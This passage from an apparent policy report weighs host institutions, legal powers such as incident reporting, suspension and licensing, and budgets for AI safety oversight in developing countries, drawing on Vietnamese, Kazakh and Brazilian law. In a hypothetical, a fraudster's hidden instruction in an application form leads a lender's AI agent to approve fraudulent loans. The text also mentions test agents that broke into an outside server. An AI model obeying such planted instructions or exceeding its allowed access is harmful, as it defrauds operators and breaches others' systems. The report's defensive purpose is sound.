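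Eleven months later, at a September 2026 meeting of China and all 11 ASEAN states, Vietnam proposed joint research, closer cooperation on safety testing and shared methods of assessing risk, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam seeks to build safe AI future with China, ASEAN* (2026). This suggests that at least one member of the network thinks joint testing still has to be arranged, though it does not prove that the network is idle. Including China would add expertise that the region lacks, but it could also make American and British agencies less willing to share sensitive findings with the group.

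The African AI Safety Institute was at an earlier stage when Segun and colleagues proposed it in 2025. Their plan also includes an early warning system, tests in more than 25 African languages and an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security. They report that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. This is a good reason to pool the continent's few specialists, but it may also limit the institute's usefulness, since in most member states nobody would be responsible for acting on its warnings. As with the ASEAN network, it is unclear who would fund the institute.

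An article for the Atlantic Council goes further and suggests that regional capacity "may ultimately prove more valuable than establishing isolated national institutions". It cites the Smart Africa AI Council as a start. This is probably right for language tests, since Kenya and Tanzania have no reason to write separate tests in Swahili. It is less convincing for responding to an attack, because if a supplier's servers fail in one country, the people who can inspect that supplier work for that country's central bank.

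### How the five compare

The table rates the arrangements for a country with few specialists. The ratings are judgements based on the cases above, and a strong or badly run host could change any of them.

| Arrangement | Speed | Cost | Independence | Access to secret information | Ability to act on findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New institute | Slow, often years | Highest | Good, if its founding rules protect publication | Possible, after clearances and agreements | Advice only, unless a law adds powers |
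| Unit in the cyber agency or CERT | Weeks | Low | Depends on the parent ministry; poor inside a security service | Usually the best | Fast warnings, few orders |
| Coordinating office | Months | Low | Weak, because it works for ministers | Some, through its members | Can bring ministries together but seldom compel them |
| Existing regulator | Weeks or months | Low to moderate | Often good, where the law protects its head | Mostly limited to its own sector | Strong in its sector, weak elsewhere |
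| Shared body | Years | Shared, plus a contact in each country | Good against any one government, less so against a main funder | Poor, because members may not trust each other | None without a national partner |

The weight each column deserves depends on the country. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sorts developing countries by their capability and by what they want from AI governance. It measures capability by infrastructure, research, capital, skills and the strength of public institutions, and judges what a country wants by its strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships.

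One classification sorts countries into four types. "Development-first" countries have low to medium capability and see AI mainly as a means to better farming, schools and health care. Most members of the African Union are of this type, including Kenya and Nigeria. For them, a unit in a working CERT or regulator makes the most sense, because a new institute would compete with farming, schools and health care for the same few engineers.

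"Rule-balancing" countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia have medium capability and like to coordinate with their neighbours through non-binding rules. They can staff a coordinating office and contribute something to a regional network. India and Brazil, and South Africa on some issues, are "sovereignty-shaping" countries, with large markets and ambitions to write their own rules. The case for a new institute is strongest there. "External-embedding" countries, such as the Pacific island states, have few regulators or specialists and rely on rules written elsewhere. They have the most to gain from a shared body, with one named official in each country to receive its warnings.

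Matching an arrangement to each type is harder in practice. India is in the most capable group but still had not formally established its institute after 20 months, while South Africa has waited ten years for a cyber centre. Data centres and patents show what a country might be able to afford, but they are weak evidence of whether its officials can open an office or get a hospital to install a patch. Cai and Guan also warn that a country can fit more than one type and that its classification can change. The grouping is therefore useful for narrowing the options, but a government then has to look at its actual agencies.

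### A procedure for choosing

The steps below start by ruling out unsuitable hosts. Giving each arrangement a score in every column and adding up the scores would be a mistake, because a cheap, fast body that can't get anyone to act could still get the highest total.

1. For each risk in the scope, write down the decision that would reduce it and the office that can take that decision today.
2. Strike out any host that builds, buys or promotes the systems under review, or uses them to watch the government's critics. If no other host is left, arrange for an outside body to receive every finding.
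3. Ask each remaining host for an occasion in the past year when it got another institution to change something within a month.
4. Of the hosts that can give an example, choose the one that can start soonest. Cover its gaps through written agreements with the offices that have the missing powers.
5. Set a date about a year ahead to keep, move or close the unit.

Suppose that on 4 January 2027, eight weeks before the tax agency files its plan, the illustrative country's cabinet considers where to place the function. Three decisions matter. The central bank's governor can order an inspection of the lenders' shared supplier. The tax agency's director decides what the agent may change, and the finance minister can overrule him. The managers of banks and hospitals decide when to patch their servers.

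Every host passes the second step, since the invented CERT belongs to the communications ministry and does no surveillance. The third step removes the data protection authority, which has sent many letters but cannot name anyone who changed a system because of them. The central bank and the CERT pass this step. The central bank made two banks replace an unsafe card processor last year, and the CERT got 14 hospitals to patch a file server in nine days.

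The timetable rules out the slower options. At India's pace, a new institute would still lack a formal constitution in September 2028. At Malaysia's pace, a coordinating office would open on 20 April 2027, almost a month after the team's answer to the tax agency is due. A shared body would probably take longer than either. The central bank could start immediately, but it has no authority over the tax agency or the hospitals. The CERT has no formal power over the tax agency either, but its engineers can test the agent and it already deals with every institution on the list.

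The cabinet therefore places a two-person unit in the CERT, with one member on loan from the central bank. Under a written agreement, the bank's supervisors must decide within two working days of a serious warning whether to order checks. A cabinet instruction, which covers the tax agent, bars public agencies from letting an AI agent amend records before the unit has given its opinion. It also requires a minister who rejects the opinion to sign a statement of reasons. The data protection authority receives a copy of each opinion, so at least one body outside the ministry knows what the unit advised.

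The finance minister can still approve a dangerous AI agent, but he can't claim he wasn't warned. In a country whose CERT belonged to the intelligence service, the second step would have ruled out the CERT as host. The central bank would then be the better choice, though the cabinet would have to find someone else to review the tax agent.

### Early signs that the choice was wrong

A unit can cover the right risks and still be in the wrong part of government. The usual sign is that its advice is good but nobody follows it. To notice this early, the unit should record when the foreign source published each warning, when the people at risk received it and when they acted.

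Suppose that in its first six months the illustrative country's unit passes on five warnings to banks and two to hospitals, all within two days. The banks act on all of theirs within a week, but the hospitals have done nothing after 40 days. The agreement with the central bank most likely explains the difference, since the health ministry has not signed one. Signing a similar agreement with the health ministry would be a better remedy than moving the unit to a new host.

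Other problems are harder to fix. If the unit's two members spend 70% of their hours on ordinary ransomware, the CERT has absorbed them into its regular work, and the government should protect their time or move them. If ministers have rejected three opinions in a row and kept their reasons secret, the unit is too close to the people it advises.

Each of the other arrangements has its own signs of failure. A coordinating office is failing when ministries send progressively more junior people to its meetings, and a new institute is failing when it starts a second year without a director. A central bank that leads for the whole government may advise banks very well but offer no help to hospitals. For members of a regional body, a warning sign is learning of its warnings from the press before the body tells them.

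An oversight function with only two staff can move to another host institution in a week, which is a reason not to name the host in legislation for the first year. But the American centre's changes of name and purpose show the danger of never naming it in law.

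## Giving the body legal powers it can use

The illustrative country's two-person unit can test the tax agency's AI agent, and a cabinet instruction requires the agency to wait for the unit's opinion. But the unit cannot make a private hospital disclose which model its chatbot runs on, and foreign developers do not have to answer its letters. A government could change this with anything from a clause in a purchase contract to a licence requirement for every new model.

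Developing countries have already written some of these powers into law. Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and the government published an English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kazakhstan passed its own law, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a month earlier. Brazil's parliament is still considering an AI bill, but the country's regulators have used older powers in the meantime.

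### Conditions on buyers and operators

A government can add conditions to its own contracts almost immediately. These conditions bind whoever signs, often a local reseller or a cloud company, and can require the seller to name the underlying model, give notice before changing it, keep logs and report incidents to the CERT. If a foreign company breaks the terms, the ministry can withhold payment without going to a court abroad. Someone has to draft the clauses once, after which checking a contract against them might take half a day.

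Contract conditions do not work when the buyer is too small to negotiate them. A ministry that spends a few thousand dollars a year on a cloud service will probably have to accept the standard terms. Free accounts involve no purchase contract, so a staff policy has to cover officials who use them.

Under Kazakhstan's law, government agencies publish lists of trusted high-risk AI systems for their sectors, and an owner who wants a system listed must first have it audited. A ministry could give preference to listed products, although the law does not require it. The checks that the law adds for AI cover training data and banned functions, so a buyer worried about hidden instructions in a taxpayer's letter would still need its own test.

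Duties on banks, power companies and hospitals achieve more, because these operators need the state's permission to do business and their existing supervisors can enforce the duties. The duties affect a foreign developer only through its customers. For example, a bank that must keep logs will look for a product that provides them.

Brazil's regulators have imposed duties on the use of AI without an AI law, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). Since April 2025 the telecoms regulator has required operators that use AI to follow eight principles, including reliability, fairness and pluralism. The Federal Council of Medicine's rules, in force since August 2026, leave the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to the doctor and forbid AI systems from telling patients a diagnosis directly.

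The medical rule is much easier to enforce because an inspector can open a hospital's app and see whether it tells patients what illness they have. Proving that software for managing a telephone network lacks "pluralism" would be hard for anyone. A small state should write duties that an inspector can check in an afternoon, such as keeping 90 days of logs or having a named person who can switch the agent off.

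Supervisors already visit large banks, so a few questions about AI would add perhaps a day to each inspection. The usual gap is an unsupervised supplier, such as the one the illustrative country's small lenders share. The central bank can close this gap by requiring each lender to include a right of inspection in its contract with the supplier.

Vietnam's law also gives operators a financial reason to be careful. If a high-risk system causes damage even though the operator ran it properly, the operator must usually compensate the victim. The operator can then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer, subject to any agreement between them. A large bank can negotiate such an agreement before it buys, but a microfinance lender that accepted a developer's online terms may have to bear the loss itself.

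Another Vietnamese rule would be risky to copy. The prime minister lists important AI applications in essential sectors, and these must run on national AI infrastructure. This gives the state more control over them, but a government data centre may be less secure than the foreign cloud it replaces. Developers of closed models may also refuse to install them there, which would leave hospitals and power companies with only open-weight models, even if those are unsuitable.

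### Duties that bind the developer

The mildest duty on a developer is to hand over safety documents it has already produced for another state. The duty would apply to any company that sells access to a frontier model in the country, directly or through a reseller. The company has already done most of the work, and the unit mainly needs staff time to read the documents. Some local firms will also have documents to share. Dias reports an interviewee's view that the companies carrying out AI assurance in developing countries are mostly those with international clients, and that rules such as the EU's drive their interest.

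To enforce the duty, the government needs someone it can send a demand to. Vietnam's law requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a legal contact point in the country. If a system needs compulsory certification, its provider must have an office or an authorised representative there.

The contact-point requirement may miss the most capable models, because providers classify their own systems. Vietnam's medium-risk class covers systems that could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. A provider could plausibly put a general-purpose chatbot in that class and would then not need a contact point. The illustrative country could avoid this by basing the requirement on the triggers it already publishes for reviews, such as the developer's own cyber risk rating.

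Vietnam's routine disclosure rules do not cover source code, detailed algorithms or model parameters. That limit is worth copying, because a two-person unit could do little with a developer's source code and would have to protect it from theft. During an inspection, however, Vietnamese officials can demand technical files, system logs and training data to find out what caused an incident.

A company can evade a duty to hand over documents by sending only its public system card and claiming that it has provided everything required. It may also argue that it cannot share documents it gave EU regulators in confidence. The law should require the company to list each document it withholds and explain why. If the company ignores the demand, the government can publicise the refusal and stop public bodies from renewing contracts for the product. A fine is unlikely to achieve much more if the company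 has no assets in the country.

A duty to report serious incidents is more valuable, because a warning about one bank's AI agent can protect other banks. Vietnam's duty covers developers, providers, operators and users. Developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Everyone reports through a single government portal, so a hospital does not have to work out which ministry is responsible. The law sets no deadline in hours or days, whereas the California and New York laws do. It leaves the details to the government.

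Vietnam defines a serious incident broadly, to include events that only pose a risk of significant harm, and defines a "user" as anyone who interacts directly with an AI system. Read literally, the rules require a student who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot to record it and notify the state. If people obeyed, the portal would fill with minor complaints, and if they didn't, officials would get used to people ignoring the duty. The illustrative country should limit the duty to providers and operators of critical services, and let everyone else report voluntarily.

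Incidents in a developer's internal tests are harder to cover. Vietnam's law applies to foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. If agents in a test abroad broke into a server in Hanoi, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, lawyers could argue over whether the developer had taken part in AI activities in Vietnam. A clearer rule would apply to any developer whose system gains unauthorised access to a computer in the country, wherever the system runs. The rule would still be hard to enforce, but a company that later wanted public contracts would have a reason to comply.

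Kazakhstan's law has a different gap. When owners identify a risk involving one of the banned functions, such as manipulation that causes harm, they must act at once and shut the system down if necessary. But the AI law does not require them to inform the state, so other companies could learn nothing from an accident.

The CERT can take these calls at little extra cost, though following up takes longer. People don't report problems when they expect to be fined for calling. The law can reduce that fear by exempting operators from penalties for discovering a problem late, provided they report it promptly and honestly once they find it.

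### Suspending a model or licensing it

An emergency power to suspend use binds the domestic operator, so it works even when the developer refuses to cooperate. The central bank can tell lenders to disconnect an AI agent from their payment systems, and their staff can do so in minutes if they have practised. Vietnam's authorities can require a provider or operator to suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. They can also stop an older system during the law's transition period if they decide it could cause serious harm.

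The order should remove the model's access and leave the service running. If a hospital uses an agent to schedule operations, staff will have to schedule them by hand, which is possible only if someone still knows how. The main burden of the power is therefore that each critical service has to practise working without the model once or twice a year. A hospital that has dismissed its schedulers will ask for an exemption, and the minister will probably grant it.

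Suspension is also easy to abuse. Before an election, a minister could use a vaguely worded power to block a chatbot that criticises the government. Vietnam's law sets no maximum length for a suspension. The illustrative country should restrict the power to a published list of critical services and exclude services that mainly publish or discuss information. It could also make orders lapse after 72 hours unless a court extends them, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed for the United States.

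Licensing is the strongest power, because it forbids use until the state agrees. India came close to it when its IT ministry issued an advisory, under a law from 2000, that required technology companies to get approval before launching new AI tools. The government withdrew the requirement after strong objections from industry, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025). The rule would have required officials to assess every new tool, including those from small Indian firms.

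Licensing foreign models would be even less practical in the illustrative country. If developers released 60 new models and major updates in a year, and each took two officials three weeks to assess, those two officials could finish about 16 and would have no time for other work. They would have to approve the other 44 without assessing them or leave them waiting. A developer kept waiting could block the country's users, some of whom would get around the block with a VPN.

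Vietnam's law licenses particular uses instead. A high-risk system cannot go into service until someone has assessed whether it meets the law's requirements. The prime minister's list determines which systems a registered or recognised organisation must certify, and providers of other high-risk systems may assess their own. This reduces officials' work, but a self-assessment is only as reliable as the company that makes it. For a country with two specialists, the cabinet's rule on agents that amend records is already a small licence of this sort.

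### Models without a supplier

Each of these powers requires a person or company that the government can give orders to. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, an order to its developer does not affect that copy. The developer may also have no customers or income in the country, and it will usually not know that the person downloading the model is there. A ban on unlicensed models would stop a cautious hospital from using one but would do little to stop a criminal with a copy on a laptop.

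The government can still bind organisations that use these models openly, and Vietnam's definitions are useful for this. A "developer" includes anyone who fine-tunes all or part of a model (trains it further for a particular purpose) and directly controls the methods, data or parameters. A "provider" is anyone who offers a system under their own name, whoever built it. A local company that downloads a model, trains it on loan records and sells it to lenders under its own brand can therefore be responsible as both developer and provider.

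Kazakhstan regulates the data that AI systems process. Anyone processing legally restricted data with an open AI system must comply with the country's information technology law. The law also recognises "local" systems, which run inside their owner's network without a connection to public networks, and requires them for restricted data. This limits leaks but does not prevent a model from giving bad advice.

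Governments have good reasons to keep these rules light. Dias notes that open-weight models let ministries and small firms build tailored products more cheaply and depend less on foreign vendors. An operator could simply record which version it downloaded and from where, what it changed, and who can switch the model off. When researchers find a flaw in that version, the CERT will know whom to call. The country can rely only on criminal law and better-protected computers against people who hide what they are running.

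### What Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Brazil have enacted

| Country | Status | Provisions for frontier models | Penalties and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | In force since 1 March 2026 | None; the law mentions general-purpose models only as technology to develop | Most systems already in use have until 2027 to comply |
| Kazakhstan | In force since 18 January 2026 | None; a category for highly autonomous systems leaves their rules to other laws | The AI law leaves penalties to other laws |
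| Brazil | Bill passed by the Senate in December 2024 and still in the lower house | None in force | No AI law to enforce; regulators use existing powers |

Neither law in force sets a threshold for the most capable models or requires anyone to test them for hacking or biological capabilities. This is surprising in Vietnam's case. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* traces many of the Vietnamese law's concepts to the EU's AI Act, which does have rules for such models. Vietnam adopted the Act's risk classes but not its rules for frontier models. Vietnamese officials can inspect a high-risk medical product but have no specific power to ask how the underlying model could help an attacker.

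Kazakhstan's category for highly autonomous systems covers only systems whose decisions people cannot correct or cancel, so it can exclude AI agents even though it sounds as if it were written for them. For example, an agent that changes 5,000 tax records overnight would fall outside the category if a clerk could reverse the changes the next morning. A state that wants to regulate agents should consider what they can do before anyone notices.

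It is too early to know how well officials will use either law. In Vietnam, systems that were running before March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, and those in health care, education and finance have until 1 September 2027. Banks therefore get one of the longest delays, although they are among the most likely targets. The law also leaves the government to set the details of administrative penalties. An August 2026 decree set penalties for breaking Vietnam's cybersecurity and data protection laws, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, but it does not cover the AI law.

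Kazakhstan's AI law came with a second law, *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), which amends other laws on AI and digitalisation. A company has to read several statutes to find out the penalties for breaching the AI law.

Brazil's bill has moved slowly. The lower house planned to vote on 27 May 2026 but repeatedly postponed the vote because of political disagreements and the year's elections. On 5 November its special committee was still waiting for the lead deputy's opinion, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), an article from the paper's automated newsroom that cites the parliamentary record. The bill goes back to the Senate if the lower house changes it. Most of the Senate's text would take effect 730 days after publication, so most of a law published on 1 March 2027 would apply from the end of February 2029.

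Part of the complication was constitutional. The law firm Barbieri Advogados explains in *Brazil's AI Act* that only Brazil's executive may propose new administrative structures. The government therefore had to send a second bill in December 2025 to create the governance system. A government drafting a law should check who has the right to create the body before parliament spends two years on the text.

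The lead deputy, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, argued in November that ordinary legislation cannot keep up with AI and that the rules need a way to change often, according to Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026). Vietnam's law has that flexibility because many of its articles require the government to supply the details by decree, but companies cannot know their exact duties until the decrees appear. The illustrative country could put the powers in the law and the triggers in a short annex that a minister reviews every year.

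In July 2024 Nigeria's competition and consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million over its use of Nigerians' data. The commission used a law that was not about AI, and the fine was the largest penalty in the Tony Blair Institute's examples. This shows that a developing country can use existing law to penalise a foreign technology company. But Meta has a huge number of Nigerian users, while a frontier developer may have few customers in a smaller country and no assets there for a court to seize.

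### Privacy law and access to evidence

A government investigating a fraud may want to see what the fraudster typed into a chatbot. If the chatbot's developer is American, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts access to those messages. According to Dias, the law forbids companies to give people's communications to foreign authorities, even in anonymised form, without a mutual legal assistance treaty or an agreement under another US law, the CLOUD Act. It also covers documents and videos stored in the cloud, and it has already caused difficulties in court cases in many countries.

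System cards and test results don't normally contain private messages, so the duty to hand over safety documents should rarely conflict with this law. In other cases, investigators can often avoid the conflict by asking the local bank for its own logs. This works only if the bank kept them, which is a good reason for the contract to require logs.

A country's own data protection rules can also make testing expensive. Dias gives the example of AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya that wanted to assess AI safety without breaking Kenya's data protection law or other countries' rules against moving data abroad. It used federated learning, in which the data stay on local devices, together with blockchain cryptography, both of which are costly and difficult to set up. Dias thinks simple anonymisation could have protected people equally well at much lower cost.

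That may be too optimistic for some data, because a few unusual details can often identify a person. But many tests don't need data about real people. In a trial that Brazil's data protection authority supervises, one company works with synthetic data, while another replaces names with codes and keeps the records in a secure environment. The illustrative country's data protection authority could publish two pages of guidance along these lines. The unit would first write letters from invented taxpayers. If it needed real records, it would run the test on the tax agency's own computers.

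### Trade threats and market size

Fear of US retaliation may stop a bill before parliament sees it, because a trade minister who wants to protect garment exports could object even without an actual threat. Dias reports that the EU's AI Act drew tariff threats because it applies to companies based abroad, and expects that developing countries with similar rules could face the same response. This prediction is reasonable, and most developing countries are less able than the EU to withstand such pressure, especially if they depend on foreign aid.

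Careful drafting can lower the risk. A foreign government has less to complain about if the duties apply equally to local and foreign companies, require only existing documents and exclude source code. The trade ministry should also check the country's agreements, and any it is negotiating with the United States, for promises about source code, data transfers or digital regulation. The government needs to know before signing a trade deal whether it would ban the document duty.

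Countries with large markets have more room to insist that AI companies comply. Dias puts India's share of ChatGPT's visitors at 16% and Brazil's at 5.8%, behind only the United States. *REGULAR A INTELIGÊNCIA ARTIFICIAL SEM SUFOCAR O FUTURO*, a newspaper column by Diniz and Garcia Redondo (2026), cites OpenAI figures that rank Brazil second in the world for developers who use the company's API. Brazilians send ChatGPT about 215 million messages a day.

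Many users pay nothing, but firms that build on an API do, so Brazil's developers are a better measure of its bargaining power than its message count. They also make Brazil vulnerable, because if OpenAI withdrew in a dispute, it would lose those customers, but thousands of local products might stop working the same day.

India's experience suggests that a large market gives a government only limited leverage over AI developers. India has the second-largest group of ChatGPT users in the world, yet its government gave up on requiring approval before launch. Companies had a strong reason to fight that rule because it could delay every product. They would have much less reason to fight a request for a contact address or a copy of an existing report. The illustrative country has a tiny fraction of India's users, so it should ask developers only for things that place little burden on them.

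### A minimum package for the illustrative country

The illustrative country's institutions already have the powers to do most of what the unit needs. The legal bases below are invented, and a real government's lawyers would have to check each one.

| Power | Under existing law | What needs a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in public contracts | The finance ministry adds standard clauses to its procurement rules | Nothing |
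| Duties on critical operators | The central bank issues a directive to banks and lenders; the health ministry changes hospital licence conditions | A similar power for the energy ministry over private power companies |
| Safety documents from developers | The unit asks by letter and publishes who replied | A duty to reply and to name a contact |
| Serious incident reports | Banks and public agencies report to the CERT under current cyber rules | A duty on other critical operators and foreign providers |
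| Emergency suspension | The central bank for lenders; the cabinet for public agencies | A 72-hour power for private hospitals and power companies |
| Licence for models | Not used | Not recommended |

The finance ministry could issue the contract clauses in February 2027, before the tax agency files its plan for the AI agent. The central bank's directive might follow in April, after lenders have had a month to comment. The new law can then be short, with the missing duties, the suspension power and its limits, and a rule that staff must keep companies' documents confidential. The cabinet should introduce it without waiting for a general AI law that also has to settle copyright and employment.

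Suppose that on a Tuesday in June 2027, before parliament has passed any new law, a small lender notices that its AI agent has approved 140 loans to accounts that one fraudster controls. The fraudster had hidden an instruction in the application form. The lender calls the CERT that afternoon, as the directive requires. The unit learns from the agent's supplier that 11 other lenders use the same agent, and by evening the governor has ordered all 12 to disconnect it from payments. Their staff approve loans by hand until Friday, which annoys customers but stops the losses.

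The unit also writes to the developer in California to ask whether anyone else has reported the same trick. The developer might take three weeks to reply, or never reply, and it is free to ignore the letter until the new law passes. The lenders' money is safe even without a reply, because every order that mattered on Tuesday went to someone inside the country.

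## Setting a budget and finding staff

The illustrative country's oversight unit has two people, and the CERT and the central bank already pay them. A minister who has read about the British institute may want a staff of 40. The finance ministry will ask what other countries spend, but the published figures are confusing, and two of them for the same American body differ by a factor of eight.

### What existing bodies spend

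| Body | Amount | Year | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's institute | £66 million (about $88 million) | 2025/26 | One year's planned allocation |
| Britain's institute | £240 million | Granted in 2025 | Probably several years' money |
| Britain's institute | £360 million (about $480 million) | Reported in May 2026 | Apparently all government support since 2023 |
| US centre | $82.7 million | Requested for 2025 | All of NIST's AI research, standards and testing, with 72 posts |
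| US centre | Up to $10 million | 2024 and 2026 | The centre alone |
| US centre | $27 million | Requested for 2027 | The centre alone |
| EU | $51 million | 2025 | Unclear whether annual |
| Canada | $36.5 million | 2025 | Unclear whether annual |
| Brazil | $7 million | Initial allocation | Trust and safety |
| India | $2 million | Initial allocation | Trust and safety |

The high American figure comes from Dias, whose brief says that the US institute received $82 million in 2025. The brief cites NIST's budget submission to Congress (NIST, 2024), but the cited page shows a request. NIST had $35 million for AI work and requested $47.7 million more for a two-part programme that included the institute. Congress instead kept the 2024 funding structure until the end of September 2025 (Public Knowledge, 2025). The 2024 law had provided up to $10 million to establish the institute, according to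 FedScoop.

The $10 million a year in recent press reports is about right. The 2026 law reserves at least $55 million for NIST's AI work and up to $10 million for the centre, according to the text Federal Budget IQ quotes. A letter to Congress on ARI's website (2026) gives the same sums but omits "up to", which makes the $10 million look like a fixed amount instead of a maximum.

For 2027, NIST asked for $16 million on top of the centre's existing $11 million. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give the total as $28 million, apparently because they measure the increase from the 2026 law, while NIST measures it from an adjusted base. Congress was still working on the request in June 2026.

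DSIT (2025), the parent department of Britain's institute, allocated it £66 million for 2025/26. A Bloomberg column in Mint reports that the institute got £240 million from the government in 2025. That is more than three and a half years of funding at £66 million a year, so it is probably a multi-year settlement that includes the annual budget. The £360 million in The Indian Express seems to be a running total. Dias's figure for Britain, $65 million, is too low for 2025/26. Its source dates from October 2024, before DSIT published the allocation. Dias's European and Canadian figures come from the same source and need checking before anyone quotes them as yearly budgets.

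India's $2 million is about 0.16% of its national AI mission's budget, and Brazil's $7 million is about the same share of its AI plan. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put Brazil's share less precisely, at under 0.5% of $4.25 billion, which would allow up to $21 million for oversight through 2028.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard also write that the institutes in the international network have an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff. For the 11 members they count, that average implies a total of $110 million. If Dias's figures are even roughly annual, Britain, the EU and Canada alone spend more than that, so the true average must be higher. The $10 million figure may still be about right for a typical institute.

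### Where the money goes

Britain's institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT's latest annual report. Its budget is up to £660,000 per technical employee, although most of these staff can earn no more than £145,000. Much of the rest must pay for computing, contracts and grants to outside researchers.

NIST's request for 2027 is more detailed, because it divides the $16 million increase by type of expense. Pay and benefits for 34 new posts take 32%, and outside contracts and services take 35%. Equipment, maintenance and supplies account for 15%, communications and utilities for 12%, and grants and travel for the remaining 6%. Model access and secure rooms aren't listed separately, so their cost is probably spread over several categories. An AI research scientist would earn at least $144,000. NIST also reduces the first year's salary bill by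 a quarter, because it doesn't expect to fill every post at once.

With the extra money, the centre would publish only eight evaluation reports in 2027 instead of four. If it did nothing else, each would cost about $3.4 million. NIST also justifies the increase as a way to promote the worldwide adoption of American AI, which an importing country should keep in mind when it reads the centre's assessments of Chinese models.

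### What it costs to test an agent

Dias illustrates testing costs with HELM, a benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2022. Testing 30 models on 42 sets of tasks cost $38,001 for access to closed models and took about 19,500 hours on GPUs, the processors that run AI models. HELM mostly scores a model's answers to single questions. An agent may take dozens of steps on each task and use more tokens at every step, so those figures are a poor guide to today's costs.

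*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, collects newer figures on evaluation costs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project, spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per attempt at a task. That paid for one pass, and eight passes would cost about $320,000. Repeats matter because agents are inconsistent. On one customer-service benchmark, success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row.

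Smaller tests are much cheaper. *SecProbe* (2026) estimates about $5,000 for running nine models, each with two sets of agent software, on 353 tasks about software vulnerabilities. *Risky-Bench* (2026) estimates about $1,500 for safety tests of seven everyday-assistance agents, but the prices and token counts it lists come to about $2,400. Discounts for repeated input might explain the difference, but a cautious official would budget for the higher sum. It is also easy to forget the cost of grading. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of web research, collecting the answers cost about $1,800 and having other models check them cost another $1,100.

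Spending more to run an AI agent does not guarantee a better score. On one web-browsing benchmark, one agent got 40% of the tasks right for $1,577, while another got 42% right for $171.

The price of a given level of capability is falling quickly, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out. But the best models have become larger and reason for longer, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running benchmarks has stayed flat or risen. A country should therefore pay less each year to test the cheap models its ministries already use, but its costs probably won't fall if it tries to measure every new frontier model.

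Hacking tests are the most expensive kind because the agents need so many tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the longest tasks that leading models completed 80% of the time went from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14.

At the mid-2026 prices in the Bank for International Settlements bulletin, an attempt that uses 50 million tokens costs $2,500 to $5,000 on Claude Mythos Preview and $500 to $1,000 on other leading models. Twenty tasks with three attempts each could cost up to $300,000 on Mythos, or $60,000 on another leading model. With the 2.5-million-token limit, the same tests would cost at most $15,000 and $3,000, but the scores would be far too low.

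A cheap test may still show how fast models are improving. Redwood Research finds that the trend barely slows when testers cap spending at a small fraction of what a human would cost. But in the British results, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a test with a small budget may understate progress.

Testers can save money by limiting what each run may spend. Inspect, the British institute's free software, tracks spending, and the experiments in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used it with such a limit. Testers can also stop a run once its outcome is predictable, using a method described in *EarlyEval* (2026). When a ministry is choosing among many products, testers can give all of them a few tasks, drop the weakest and repeat with the rest. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) reports that, on one coding benchmark, this method met its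 target for a good choice at 6.6% of the cost of testing everything.

Subscriptions may be cheaper still. *FutureSim* (2026) ran two of the most expensive models on plans that cost about $220 a month each, and metered access might have cost ten times as much. But a developer can change a plan's limits or the model behind it. The unit should check that the terms allow testing, and should not refuse a ministry's project because of a result it can't repeat.

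### Three budgets for the illustrative country

The salaries and the costs of laptops, secure rooms, contracts and travel in these budgets are invented. A senior specialist earns $36,000 a year, an engineer or analyst $24,000 and a support worker $15,000, and pensions and insurance add 20%. A real government should replace these salaries with figures from its central bank's pay scale and a few recent job offers from local banks.

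The testing and computing prices come from the sources above. A local test has 200 tasks, like those for the tax agency's agent, and repeats each one eight times. At $1.84 per attempt, the 1,600 attempts cost about $3,000. A long hacking test of one leading model costs $60,000. A subscription costs $220 a month. Renting an H100, a powerful GPU, costs $2.50 an hour, according to the Hugging Face article. Dias quotes up to $64,000 a month for Google Cloud's most powerful GPUs, so comparing suppliers and renting by the hour can save money.

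| Yearly cost in thousands of dollars (invented case) | Desk of 5 | Unit of 15 | Institute of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries, pensions and insurance | 162 | 457 | 1,728 |
| Model access | 26 | 218 | 919 |
| Computing and laptops | 11 | 50 | 430 |
| Secure facilities | 10 | 60 | 500 |
| Outside contracts and travel | 40 | 150 | 600 |
| Reserve of 10% | 25 | 94 | 418 |
| **Total** | **274** | **1,029** | **4,595** |

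The desk has two senior specialists, two analysts and a support worker. Their salaries total $135,000, or $162,000 with pensions and insurance. Six local tests cost $18,000, and three subscriptions cost $8,000. The computing budget covers 400 GPU hours for $1,000 and five laptops for $10,000. The secure facility is a locked room with a safe, which is secure enough for companies' confidential answers but not for an unreleased model.

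Five people can read the important system cards, pass on foreign warnings, test a government AI agent every two months and keep working when someone is ill. They can't measure a frontier model's hacking skills. They also can't answer the phone all night, because staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. The CERT's duty officer would still have to take the night calls.

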